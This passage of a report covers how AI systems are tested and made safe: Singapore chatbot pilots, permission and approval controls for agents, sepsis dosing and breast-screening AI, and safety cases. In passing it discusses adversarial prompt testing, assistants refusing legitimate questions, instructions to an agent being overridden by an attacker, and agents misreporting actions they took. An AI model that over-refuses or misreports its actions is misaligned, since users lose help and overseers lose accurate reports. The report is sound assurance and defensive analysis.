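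*Job Matching with Personalised Insights* describes a 2026 test of an LLM that the jobs website JobStreet uses to explain to candidates how well they fit a vacancy. The testing firm AIDX copied invented candidate profiles and changed one detail at a time, such as race, gender, language or the prestige of past employers. It also reworded the profiles without changing their substance, and produced about 5,000 profiles in all. The reworded profiles are needed for comparison because an LLM may respond differently to any change of phrase. For example, if changing a candidate's race moves a fit score by 0.4 points on average and harmless rewording moves it by 0.5, the test shows no sign of racial bias.

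A raw count of attempts is hard to interpret when testing for adversarial prompts and unsafe content. In the AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025), the testing company PRISM Eval sent about 27,000 hostile prompts to Changi Airport's assistant. Its tool adapts each attack to the assistant's earlier replies, so the share of successful attacks depends on how effective the tool is and how long it keeps trying. PRISM Eval instead reports the average number of steps needed to get an unacceptable answer. But there is no accepted minimum for a public chatbot, so the airport had to rely on its own expectations.

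### False refusals

An application can most easily pass a test for harmful content by refusing nearly everything. A traveller who asks whether a pocketknife can go in checked luggage might get a refusal because the question mentions a knife. Changi Airport therefore counted excessive refusal as a risk. The testing company Guardrails AI checked for it by simulating about 100 conversations on each topic, based on the airport's documents.

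The metric for this risk was the share of refused requests that the assistant should have answered. It depends heavily on who is asking. Suppose the assistant wrongly refuses 2% of proper requests and correctly refuses 90% of improper ones:

| | Few improper requests | Many improper requests |
|---|---|---|
| Proper requests | 9,800 | 8,000 |
| Improper requests | 200 | 2,000 |
| Proper requests refused | 196 | 160 |
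| Improper requests refused | 180 | 1,800 |
| Share of refusals that were wrong | 52% | 8% |
| Share of proper requests refused | 2% | 2% |

The airport's metric falls from 52% to 8% even though the assistant treats travellers exactly as before. The share of proper requests that the assistant refuses is a better basis for a limit, because it measures how often a traveller with a reasonable question gets no answer.

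In the JobStreet test, strict safety controls sometimes led the system to give neutral or passive answers. A test that counts only outright refusals would miss unhelpful replies that politely avoid the question.

### Tracing a failure to its source

IMDA, Singapore Airlines and Resaro worked together on a method for tracing errors in the airline's website search assistant. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes a set of 2,800 questions. About two-thirds were wholly synthetic, and the rest were the airline's own test questions, altered with misspellings, synonyms and similar changes.

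Resaro first used an LLM to break each answer into separate claims. Suppose the correct answer is that a traveller needs a visa and a passport valid for six months, and the assistant replies that the traveller needs a visa and must print it. One of the reply's two claims is correct, so precision is 50%. The reply includes one of the two required claims, so recall is also 50%.

To find out why an answer scored poorly, Resaro measured whether the search had found all the necessary documents, whether it had also returned irrelevant ones, and whether the documents supported the answer's claims. If no document mentions printing, the model invented that requirement. If the search did not return the page about passports, the claim is missing because retrieval failed, and rewriting the model's instructions is unlikely to help.

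The last of these measures, faithfulness, needs a precise definition because, as the foundation points out, some versions require the documents to support a claim, while others require only that the documents not contradict it. The invented printing rule would fail the first version and pass the second. Even a faithful answer can still be wrong if the document is out of date.

The same approach can find out why the benefits chatbot failed to give a claimant the correct deadline:

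| What the logs contain | Likely source | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|
| The question never reached the model | Input filter | Change the blocking rule and retest improper requests |
| The search did not return the right page | Retrieval | Improve the search for the wording that claimants use |
| The search returned both an old and a current page | Document collection | Remove or label expired pages |
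| The model had the right page but gave another date | Model or system prompt | Require the answer to quote the page, or try another model |
| The model gave the right date but the claimant saw a refusal | Output filter | Adjust the filter and retest harmful replies |

IMDA also recommends running the application with and without one part. If switching off the output filter raises the share of legitimate questions answered from 88% to 93%, the filter is probably blocking answers to about 5% of them. The team then has to check how many harmful replies the filter was stopping. IMDA advises testing individual parts even when the outputs look satisfactory, because an application can give the right answer after retrieving the wrong documents.

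IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes an application from the security company Cyber Sierra that answers security questionnaires by searching company policies and past answers. Cyber Sierra traced some inaccurate answers to expired documents and old questionnaires based on them. It recorded each document's version and expiry date and made the system use only current documents. This was a better fix than telling the model to watch out for old documents, because the model could have overlooked the instruction.

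This kind of tracing works only if the application records each step. Four teams in the pilot did not have detailed enough records, and the AI Verify Foundation (2025) case study of Tookitaki's assistant recommends designing the logging at the start.

### When the judge is a language model

A language model can grade thousands of answers, but its mistakes can badly distort the result. Suppose an application gives 1,000 answers, 20 of them wrong. The grading model catches 90% of the wrong answers but also rejects 5% of the correct ones. It reports 67 failures (18 wrong answers and 49 correct ones), more than three times the real number.

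If people have measured the judge's own errors, the team can correct for them:

true failure rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Here the result is (0.067 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), or 2%. When failures are rare, a small error in the judge's estimated false alarm rate can change the result a lot. If the false alarm rate were really 6% instead of 5%, the same calculation would give a true failure rate of about 0.8%.

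For the airport assistant, Guardrails AI adjusted three automated judges over three or four rounds until they matched the criteria agreed with the airport, and people then checked a sample from each topic. Such a sample can contain far too few errors to measure how many a judge detects. If 2% of answers are wrong, a random sample of 100 contains about two wrong answers. A team could instead test the judge on about 35 answers with known errors, enough to estimate a detection rate near 90% to within roughly ten percentage points. The errors should be of harmful kinds, and the team should not have used them to adjust the judge.

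The hallucination judge compared each claim with the airport's documents. If a document gives the wrong terminal, the assistant and the judge will both accept the error because they rely on the same documents.

IMDA adds that model judges may prefer longer answers or give different verdicts on the same answer. In a contribution to the pilot's main report, PwC warns that a judge may be biased if it comes from the same family as the model it assesses, although PwC had not observed this in its own tests. Ordinary code is more dependable when the criterion is exact. For example, SoftServe did not need a language model to check whether a return date followed from the guidelines. Code is less suitable for deciding whether an email sounds like a promise, because a promise can be worded in many ways.

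### Small tests and risks left out

Most testers in the pilot used a few hundred test cases. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. If there are no failures, 50 independent prompts support an upper limit of about 6% on the failure rate, and 200 support one of about 1.5%. Test sets of these sizes are reasonable for finding common faults but too small to show that serious ones are rare.

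IMDA also repeats an incorrect claim from the pilot's main report, that roughly 10,000 prompts are enough to detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence. At that failure rate, 10,000 independent prompts have only a 63% chance of producing at least one failure, and reaching 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts.

Simulation can at least direct a limited test towards likely problems. In Guardrails AI's *Testing Changi Airport's Chatbot* (2025), a vice-president at the airport credits the simulated conversations with finding cases that the airport had overlooked or tested too little. The comment appears on the testing company's own website, but it fits the foundation's account that the team changed its priorities halfway through after seeing repeated patterns.

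Making a test larger does not help with risks outside its scope. The AI Verify Foundation's *Wealth Relationship Manager Client Engagement Mail* (2025) describes how Standard Chartered and PwC considered nine areas of risk and selected two, internal compliance and reputation. They left out financial loss and industry regulation, a category that includes mis-selling. Some of the tests are still relevant to clients' losses because they check the emails for contradictions and promises. But a bank that starts with its own reputation may give less attention to harm that clients are unlikely to notice or report.

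PwC turned the instructions in the bank's system prompt into a checklist for a model judge. This is a practical way to make vague qualities such as "completeness" testable, but it can't reveal a requirement the bank forgot to put in the prompt.

The JobStreet case study lists attributes that AIDX did not test, including age, nationality, marital status and disability. AIDX also did not test the separate system that decides which candidates qualify to see the feature. If that system wrongly leaves out older candidates, they will not see the explanation of job fit, however fair it is.

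Letting deployers choose the risks makes sense because they know their users, and a hospital should not have to spend its testing budget on a bank's risks. Keeping the results confidential may also have encouraged companies to take part. But the organisation that chooses the risks also benefits from a good result, and outsiders can't check the findings. As a reasonable compromise, the deployer could publish the risks it left out and its reasons, and the testing firm could add at least one risk of its own after speaking to people affected by the application.

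### Agents that act through tools

An agent is an application in which a language model plans a task and carries it out using tools. A benefits chatbot can give a wrong deadline, but a benefits agent might also close the wrong person's claim. The hazard table therefore needs rows for actions as well as answers, and the controls include permissions and approval steps.

IMDA recommends giving an agent only the tools and data it needs, and enforcing these limits in the surrounding system. Telling an agent never to delete records is a weak control because the model may misunderstand the instruction or an attacker may override it. If the agent's account lacks permission to delete records, the agent can't delete them through that account in either case.

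IMDA's framework describes several companies that combine such limits with human approval:

| Agent | Limit on its actions | Approval by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Dayos, for IT requests | It cannot carry out security changes or release software | An engineer approves riskier repairs |
| Tencent, for writing software | It has separate permissions for reading, editing, running commands and using the network | A user approves edits, commands and network requests |
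| Terminal 3, for payroll | It can use only specified records and has a ceiling on the total payment | The human resources director authorises the limits before each monthly run |
| OCBC, for reports on the source of a client's wealth | It drafts and checks documents but cannot accept a client | Staff review the financial information and the final report |
| X0PA, for recruitment | It ranks candidates and recommends some of them | Recruiters and managers decide on the shortlist and the final choice |

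Dayos scored each type of IT request by how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it and whether human review was practical. The agent handles about 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and waits for approval. People handle the remaining 10%. A reviewer regularly audits a sample of the automated work.

Dayos treats all the automated actions as reversible, but reversing an action does not always undo its harm. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, the impostor may copy the company's files before an engineer changes the password back the next day. The request needs an identity check before the reset, since a later audit would be too late to prevent the copying.

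Terminal 3 sets its payroll ceiling at the total base salary plus a margin. With a payroll of $1 million and a margin of 5%, special hardware would block any total above $1.05 million. The ceiling prevents a huge overpayment, but by itself would allow an extra $40,000 to go to one employee. To prevent that, the company would also need a limit for each employee. Terminal 3 also keeps salaries and bank account numbers in a protected part of the system, so the agent cannot reveal them even if someone tricks it.

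Approval steps work only if people read the requests. If an agent asks for 200 approvals a day, reviewing them at 30 seconds each takes 100 minutes, and the reviewer may start clicking "yes" automatically. Tencent tries to reduce the burden by letting the agent read files without asking and by remembering some approvals. For complicated commands, it adds a plain-language explanation. It can also ask again when a new command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious.

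IMDA suggests monitoring how often reviewers reject an action and how long they take. A low rejection rate may mean that the agent is very good or that the reviewers are careless. The organisation can check which by occasionally inserting a harmless test request that a careful reviewer should reject. If reviewers approve four of 20 such requests, they are missing about a fifth of the errors, and the agent should have less freedom to propose serious actions.

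Tests of an agent must also cover its actions. An agent may tell a claimant that it has updated their address when it has changed somebody else's, so the tester has to compare the database before and after the test. IMDA recommends checking that the agent calls the right tools with the right inputs and in the right order, and that it asks for approval when required. In its case study on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA also advises testers to attempt forbidden actions and confirm that the system blocks them.

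When no approver is available, IMDA's default is for the agent not to act. This is safe when the proposed action is stopping a claimant's benefits, because the payments continue. But waiting for approval to release an emergency payment is unsafe if the claimant has no money for food, so emergency payments need a second approver and a deadline for reaching that person.

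## Two clinical examples: sepsis treatment and breast screening

English standards require the makers and users of health software to keep a clinical hazard log, which is a table of hazards. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires each entry to cover a hazard from detection through risk evaluation and mitigation to monitoring, with dates or version numbers so that a reviewer can trace every change.

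The two standards are DCB0129, for manufacturers, and DCB0160, for the hospitals and other care organisations that use their products. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the current versions are 4.2 and 3.2, both from 2018. *Clinical risk management standards* describes compliance as mandatory, but health bodies are still legally required only to "have regard to" the standards. A stronger duty to comply with information standards came into force in July 2025, and future revisions will probably use it. Manufacturers, care providers and safety officers in NHS England's focus groups named AI among the subjects the standards do not cover. NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* lists a public consultation on revising them from 29 June to 11 September 2026.

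### One entry in a hazard log

Suppose a hospital wants to use a program that recommends doses of fluid and blood pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. One entry in its log might be:

| Part of the entry | Content | Who is likely to know it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The program recommends little or no treatment for a patient with dangerously low blood pressure | Both |
| Cause | The training records include dying patients whose doctors had deliberately stopped treating low blood pressure | Manufacturer |
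| Patient harm | Organ failure or death | Hospital |
| Existing controls | A bedside monitor sounds an alarm, and a doctor prescribes every dose | Hospital |
| New control | The program withholds such a recommendation when blood pressure is below a set limit, and alerts a senior doctor | Both |
| Remaining risk | The senior doctor is busy with another patient, and this one goes untreated for longer | Hospital |

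The hospital and the manufacturer have to complete the entry together, because the hospital can't see the training records and the manufacturer doesn't know whether nurses on that ward have turned down the monitor's alarm. They also need evidence that the existing controls work, since doctors often follow a machine's wrong advice.

*Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* (2023), which adapts AMLAS to medicine, calls for a clear division of responsibilities between the manufacturer and the hospital. Under the guidance, a manufacturer that claims it can integrate and monitor its product without the hospital's help should provide clear evidence. The guidance also states that engineers and safety specialists will probably miss hazards if they look for them alone, so clinicians should take part from the start.

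The methods it lists include SHARD, a relative of HAZOP for systems in which information flows between parts. Its guide words are "omission", "commission", "early", "late" and "incorrect". Applying "omission" to a dose recommendation gives the hazard in the table. Applying "late" gives another, in which the program recommends the right dose after the patient has deteriorated.

### The AI Clinician

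Researchers at Imperial College London and the University of York worked through hazards of this kind for the AI Clinician, a program that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) describes how the developers trained the program on the records of 17,083 intensive care patients with sepsis, treated in Boston between 2001 and 2012. They cut each record into four-hour blocks and sorted the patient's condition in each block into one of 750 states. The program then learned a dose for each state by reinforcement learning, receiving a positive reward if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and a negative one if not.

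That objective does not specify any hazards. The program is penalized for a dangerous dose only if the dose affects the survival figures, and a rare one may not. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines four hazardous situations in which a dose is almost certainly too low or too high. Doctors do not agree on the best treatment for sepsis, and no simulator is good enough to explore the limits safely, so the researchers based the definitions on expert opinion and earlier studies.

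| Unsafe decision | Times a patient was at risk | Doctors' unsafe decisions | Original program compared with doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure, but no vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) | Fewer |
| High blood pressure, but the maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) | Fewer |
| Low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins, but no fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) | No significant difference |
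| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid, but the maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) | Fewer |

Each scenario consists of measurements and doses, so a computer can check it. Medicine has no agreed cut-off for low or high blood pressure, so the researchers repeated the comparison over a range of cut-offs and found the same pattern.

They then changed the training objective to subtract 30 points from the reward whenever a doctor's recorded decision matched one of the four scenarios. They chose 30 by trial and error. The doctors had made unsafe decisions at 21,489 of the 984,269 decision points. (The counts in the table total 1,000 more than this, perhaps because some decisions fit two scenarios.) The original program recommended 20,079 unsafe decisions and the retrained one 18,929, 12% fewer than the doctors made.

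Compared with the original program, however, retraining removed only 1,150 unsafe recommendations and left 94% of them in place, so the penalty is a weak control. This may be because a single state can contain patients with different blood pressures, who then all get the same dose. A filter that blocked the four combinations would remove every unsafe recommendation, but it would also block some proper treatment. For example, Festor and colleagues mention that doctors may deliberately raise the blood pressure of patients with bleeding around the brain.

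About 70% of the doctors' unsafe decisions belong to the first scenario, so the total reveals little about progress on the other three.

### What old records cannot settle

The comparison with doctors favors the program more than it should. Doctors tended to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise relatively well, and may have had good reason to. The researchers tried to exclude patients whose treatment had been limited or withdrawn, but think that some remained. Including these patients inflates the doctors' count of unsafe decisions. It also trains the program to leave low blood pressure untreated, which would be dangerous in other patients.

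The study also does not show that fewer unsafe decisions would have saved anyone. The records cover only what happened after the doses the doctors gave, so the effects of the program's doses are unknown. Festor and colleagues therefore did not compare patients' outcomes after safe and unsafe decisions. But they used a statistical method to estimate the overall value of each strategy, and got 99.5 for the original program, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the doctors. The drop from 99.5 to 90 may come entirely from the added penalties. The gap between 90 and 0 is so large that it probably reflects the difficulty of the method more than the quality of the doctors.

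The scenarios are more reliable as a way of finding faults. Specialists can examine the 18,929 remaining recommendations whether or not doctors did worse. But the scenarios don't cover every hazard. Festor and colleagues name others, such as giving rapid fluids to a patient with heart failure. None of their scenarios covers a correct dose given too late, although a program that works in four-hour blocks could well respond too late for a patient whose blood pressure collapses in minutes.

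The next step was to run the program on current patients. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a plan to test it at two NHS trusts, first in "shadow mode", with its recommendations hidden from the doctors on duty, and then with the recommendations displayed. In the second stage, according to MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 pilot study*, doctors would say whether they would intervene if the program were about to give the dose automatically. The study was due to finish in June 2023, but its registry entry, copied in AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2*, lists its status as unknown and has not changed since February 2023.

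More recent work on sepsis gives a reason to be cautious about averages. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) compared an AI system's recommendations for 6,928 patients with the original doctors' decisions. The recommendations were better overall but significantly worse in complex cases, where a doctor is most likely to want advice. In a second test, 228 American intensive care physicians each made six complex decisions. Those who saw plain recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the AI, so their judgement was a useful but incomplete safeguard. A review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026), finds that most of the evidence on AI-guided fluid treatment is still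 retrospective.

### The Swedish screening trial

Breast screening has much stronger evidence, because researchers in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström et al., 2026) reports the main results. In screening, "recall" usually means asking a woman to come back for more tests. Here we call this a "callback" and still use "recall" to mean the share of cancers that screening detects.

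In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is the European norm. In the other group, a program called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest. For scores of 8 to 10, the program also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists saw the marks only after looking at the unmarked images. They always saw the score. The researchers hoped the score would make radiologists more alert to cancer in high-risk images and less likely to raise false alarms in the others.

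The score sorted the women well. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, give the figures for the first 39,996 women in the AI group:

| AI score | Women | Readers | Cancers found | Women per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 14 |
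| No score | 306 | Two | 0 | None found |

These figures don't include cancers that a single reader missed. If the program scored a cancer as 3 and the radiologist trusted the score, the cancer would be absent from the table. It would appear later as an interval cancer, one found between two screenings or within two years after the last. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers.

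Because that takes years to measure, the researchers also planned an early check after 80,000 women. They could stop the trial if the AI group's detection rate was as low as 3 cancers per 1,000 women. The usual rate was about 5, so the trial could have continued even if AI screening missed nearly two in five of the cancers normally found. That limit was suitable for stopping a disastrous trial, but it was far too loose to use for approving a product. The AI group's actual rate was 6.1, against 5.1 in the control group, and the radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do.

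### The margin as a threshold

The researchers had to show only that AI did not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, a limit they had fixed in advance, and not that it reduced them. Such a limit, called a non-inferiority margin, works like any other threshold, except that it allows for chance. The whole 95% confidence interval around the measured ratio between the groups must lie below 1.2, not just the ratio itself.

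The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the control group 1.76, a ratio of 0.88. The interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18. Taking the control group's rate as the baseline, these ratios mean:

| Ratio | Interval cancers per 100,000 women, compared with two readers |
|---|---|
| 0.65 (lower end) | 62 fewer |
| 0.88 (measured) | 21 fewer |
| 1.18 (upper end) | 32 more |
| 1.20 (margin) | 35 more |

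The trial therefore passed, but it did not show that AI prevents interval cancers. The 12% reduction was about 82 cases against 93, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.41). The trial also passed narrowly, since two more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed the upper end of the confidence interval above 1.2. Even if the two methods were equally good, a trial with this few interval cancers would have had only about a one in four chance of passing, so a failure would have been weak evidence against the AI.

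Whether 20% is the right margin is a question about values. Lång and colleagues say they set it by considering interval cancers together with the workload. Many countries are short of breast radiologists, and a service that cannot find two readers may have to screen fewer women or make them wait. But the harm from accepting a wider margin to reduce workload falls on the women whose cancers go unnoticed. A country with plenty of radiologists could reasonably insist on 10%, and this trial would not have met that margin.

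### Higher recall, and what it consists of

Recall, the share of cancers detected, was 80.5% with AI (confidence interval 76.4% to 84.2%) and 73.8% without it (68.9% to 78.3%), a statistically significant difference. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so radiologists called back 1.5% of the women without cancer whether or not they used AI.

Recall here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the control group, a difference of 80, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. If the AI group had had the same total number of cancers as the control group and still had 82 interval cancers, its recall would have been about 77%. Roughly half of the increase in recall therefore comes from additional cancers that had not surfaced in the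 control group by the end of the follow-up.

Some of these are probably cancers that AI found years early, which could save lives. Others may be overdiagnosed, meaning that they would never have caused trouble and treating them does only harm. The early safety analysis raised some concern because it found 60 in situ cancers (those that have not spread into surrounding tissue) in the AI group and 38 in the control group. However, Gommers and colleagues found higher recall for invasive cancers but not for in situ ones. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), a position paper by an expert panel, notes that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of real benefit. The next rounds of screening should help settle the question, because cancers found early in one round should not appear in the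 next.

### Four risks and what the trial supports

A screening service that wants to copy the Swedish procedure also needs requirements for risks other than missed cancers. The first requirement in this table comes from the trial, and the others are illustrative.

| Risk | Requirement | Control | Evidence from the trial | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancer | Interval cancers increase by less than 20% compared with two readers | Two readers for a score of 10, one for the rest, and marks on suspicious areas | Ratio of 0.88, with an upper limit of 1.18 | Yes, narrowly |
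| Needless callback | Radiologists call back no larger a share of healthy women than with two readers | A radiologist makes every decision to call a woman back | 1.5% in both groups | Yes |
| System outage | Every woman gets her result within two weeks, even if the AI is down for five working days | Return to two readers, with extra reading hours arranged in advance | 306 women without a score had ordinary reading | Only for single failures |
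| Unfamiliar scanner or population | Recall on each scanner and in each group of women is at most five points below that of two readers | A silent local test, a separate cut-off for each scanner, and no AI where it fails | One type of scanner, one reading centre, no data on ethnicity | No |

Even for the supported rows, the evidence is about the whole procedure, including its radiologists. Fifteen of the 16 radiologists had more than two years' experience in breast imaging, and only those 15 could read alone. A service that let beginners read alone would need new evidence for the first two rows.

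For the third row, the trial shows that ordinary reading can absorb the 0.8% of examinations that the program failed to score. It doesn't show what happens when every score is missing. The AI group needed about 1,160 readings per 1,000 women and the control group about 2,080, so a service staffed for AI would have 80% more readings to do if it lost the program. A service that screens 1,000 women a week would need about 18 more hours of work at 50 readings an hour, the speed that Lång and colleagues assume. Most services could manage this for a week. If a manufacturer withdrew its product for six months after the service had cut radiologists' posts, results would be badly delayed. The trial could not test this because it needed the second readers for its control group throughout.

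### A new scanner or a different population

The last row matters most to anyone outside southern Sweden, and studies elsewhere suggest that the risk is real. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested another commercial program on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme that used three types of scanner. With the same cut-off for all three, the program detected 90.5% of cancers on Siemens and GE scanners but 65.7% on Philips ones. It gave Philips images lower scores, so fewer of them reached the cut-off. The manufacturer had licensed the program for all three types, and neither the screening programme nor its radiologists knew of the difference beforehand.

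A separate cut-off for the Philips scanner raised the AI's recall there to 77.1%, still well below the 94.3% that two radiologists achieved on the same scanner. The Philips group included only 35 cancers, and the researchers chose the cut-offs on the same images they used to measure the result, so 77.1% may be an overestimate. They conclude that a service may have to stop using AI on some devices.

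In the Swiss calculation, the program decided alone. Under the Swedish procedure, a radiologist would still read each of those images, but if the score was too low, a second radiologist would not. Lång and colleagues cite an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. If a new scanner pushed every score below 10, the service might miss about 44 more cancers per 100,000 women, and possibly others because the low score reassured the only reader.

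In London, the error was in the opposite direction. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes running Google's system silently at 12 sites belonging to two screening services, with a cut-off based on images from about 2016. The system would have called back 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. After two weeks, the researchers reset the cut-off, aiming for at most two percentage points more than the human readers. The first service then met that target (6.7% against 4.7%), but the second did not (10% against 4.7%). Newer scanners were probably part of the cause. In older records, the system had called back 10.9% of women scanned on one manufacturer's newer model and 6.3% of those scanned on its predecessor.

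A silent test of this kind reveals needless callbacks within two weeks, but missed cancers may take years to appear. A service can get an earlier warning by counting how many images score 10. In the Swedish trial, 7.2% of examinations did, so 1,000 images from a similar scanner should produce about 56 to 88 such scores. On the Philips scanners in Switzerland, the program flagged about a fifth as many images as on the other scanners. A similar drop in Sweden would leave about 15 scores of 10 per 1,000 images, few enough for the service to notice before it relies on the AI.

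A program could flag the usual number of women but the wrong ones. Counting scores will not reveal this error, which is harder to rule out for a new population. The Swedish gain in recall was consistent across ages and breast densities. For women with extremely dense breasts, Diagnostic Imaging (2026) gives recall as 71.1% with AI and 60% without. However, the trial collected no data on ethnicity. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues estimate that measuring recall in one group of women to within five percentage points requires 150 to 200 cancers found at screening. At the Swedish rate of about six per 1,000, a service would have to screen 25,000 to 33,000 women from that group, so most services would need to pool their results.

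## Joining the controls into a safety case and keeping it valid

If a new scanner lowers the risk scores in the Swedish screening procedure, only one radiologist may read the images of a woman with cancer, and the low score may make that radiologist less attentive. A hazard table might list "second reader" and "attentive radiologist" as two separate controls, but this single fault can weaken both.

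### Controls that fail together

Suppose the van operator lists three controls for the risk of hitting the child who steps into the road. The automatic braking fails in 5% of close encounters, the driver brakes too late in 10%, and a new warning light on the dashboard fails to help in 10%. Multiplying the three rates gives one collision in 2,000 close encounters.

The light should not have a separate figure. It comes on only when the same camera detects the child, so it stays dark whenever the detector misses. It also relies on the driver to respond, and the team has already counted the driver. Without the light's figure, the product of the remaining figures is one in 200.

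Even that assumes the camera and the driver fail independently, but low sun dazzles both. Suppose 5% of the encounters happen in low sun:

| | Low sun | Other light | All encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of encounters | 5% | 95% | 100% |
| Automatic braking fails | 60% | 2.1% | 5% |
| Driver brakes too late | 60% | 7.4% | 10% |
| Both fail | 36% | 0.16% | About 2% |

The averages are still 5% and 10%, but both controls now fail together in one encounter out of 50. With eight encounters a year, the operator should expect a collision about every six years instead of every 250.

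Separately built software can fail together too. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of one program, and ran each on a million tests. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Sharing a sensor makes joint failure more likely. Yang and colleagues point out that an error early in the chain can change the inputs of later parts, so mud on a lens may cause both a detector and the monitor that checks it to fail.

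As a simple precaution, the team can write beside each control what it needs to work, such as the camera, the driver or the network. Anything listed for more than one control is a possible shared cause of failure. The team can then estimate how often the controls that depend on it fail together when it fails.

### One threshold and two harms

Controls can also interfere with each other when nothing is broken. The vans' controller brakes when the detector's confidence score passes a threshold. A lower threshold detects more children but causes more needless emergency stops, in which vehicles behind may hit the van. In this invented example, half of the collisions with children are fatal, one needless stop in 200 causes a rear-end collision, and one rear-end collision in 100 kills somebody.

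| Score needed to brake | Encounters in which braking and driver both fail | Children killed per century | Needless stops per year | Rear-end deaths per century | All deaths per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4% | 16 | 12 | 0.06 | 16.1 |
| 0.7 | 2% | 8 | 60 | 0.3 | 8.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 6 | 600 | 3 | 9.0 |

Moving the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 halves the deaths of children with almost no added harm. Moving it to 0.5 saves two more children per century but kills 2.7 other people and causes about 270 more rear-end collisions in all. A team that looked only at the row for children would approve the move to 0.5.

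Drivers may also react to the extra stops. At the lowest threshold, each van makes about 15 needless stops a year, and some drivers may switch the system off. If they do so for just 6% of the encounters, the failure rate for children is back at 2%:

(0.94 × 1.5%) + (0.06 × 10%) ≈ 2%

The operator could decide that protecting children justifies some extra rear-end collisions, but it should make that choice knowingly. Driving past the school at 20 km/h reduces both harms, so it is worth doing before debating the threshold.

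### Claims, argument and evidence

A safety case can cover interactions like these, which have no place in a hazard table. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its claims are statements that could turn out to be false, such as "the van brakes in time for a child". Its evidence consists of test results, records and analyses. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claims, and why the smaller claims are together enough to support the overall claim.

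Paterson and colleagues note that standards and regulations for nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control already require safety cases. Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate boxes for assumptions and for the context in which a claim holds. Recording these matters because a claim that is true on dry streets may be false on wet ones. Paterson and colleagues also recommend reusable patterns for common arguments, but warn that a pattern can be dangerous in a system it does not suit.

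### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS produces the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. Its 2025 version has six stages, which Paterson and colleagues illustrate with a stop sign detector.

| Stage | What the team has to establish | Stop sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | What the component must do for the whole system to be safe | Detect a sign on the route in 95% of images within 80 metres, report a non-existent one in under 1% of images, and place signs to within 1.2 metres |
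| 2. Requirements | Measurable targets for the model that preserve the meaning of stage 1 | A mean average precision of at least 0.90 over stated ranges of weather and light |
| 3. Data | Relevant, complete, accurate and balanced data, in separate sets for development, internal testing and verification | Remove German signs that British roads do not have, and add synthetic images of heavy rain |
| 4. Learning | Good reasons for the choice of model and training method | Pick the model with the best balance of misses and false detections from those that pass |
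| 5. Verification | Success on unseen data, in tests independent of the developers | Combine fog, low light and partly hidden signs, and find how much fog the model can tolerate |
| 6. Deployment | The same performance in the real system, now and later | Repeat the tests after compressing the model for the car's computer |

A failure at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. For example, if the detector fails in fog at stage 5, the team may have to rewrite the detector's robustness requirement and collect more data.

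The example is weakest between stages 1 and 2, where a single score, mean average precision, replaces three requirements. Good results on one requirement can make up for poor results on another in this score. Paterson and colleagues say the team must show that a model with the required score also meets all three original requirements, which is much harder than measuring the score.

The 1% allowance for false detections also looks generous. At ten images a second, it permits about 360 false detections an hour, any of which could contribute to a sudden stop and a rear-end collision. Whether that is safe depends on how the rest of the car responds to an isolated detection, which AMLAS does not cover. Paterson and colleagues say teams should combine AMLAS with a method for the whole system. They developed it mainly for models trained on labelled examples, so a team with a chatbot would have to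 adapt it.

### SMIRK, from top claim to test result

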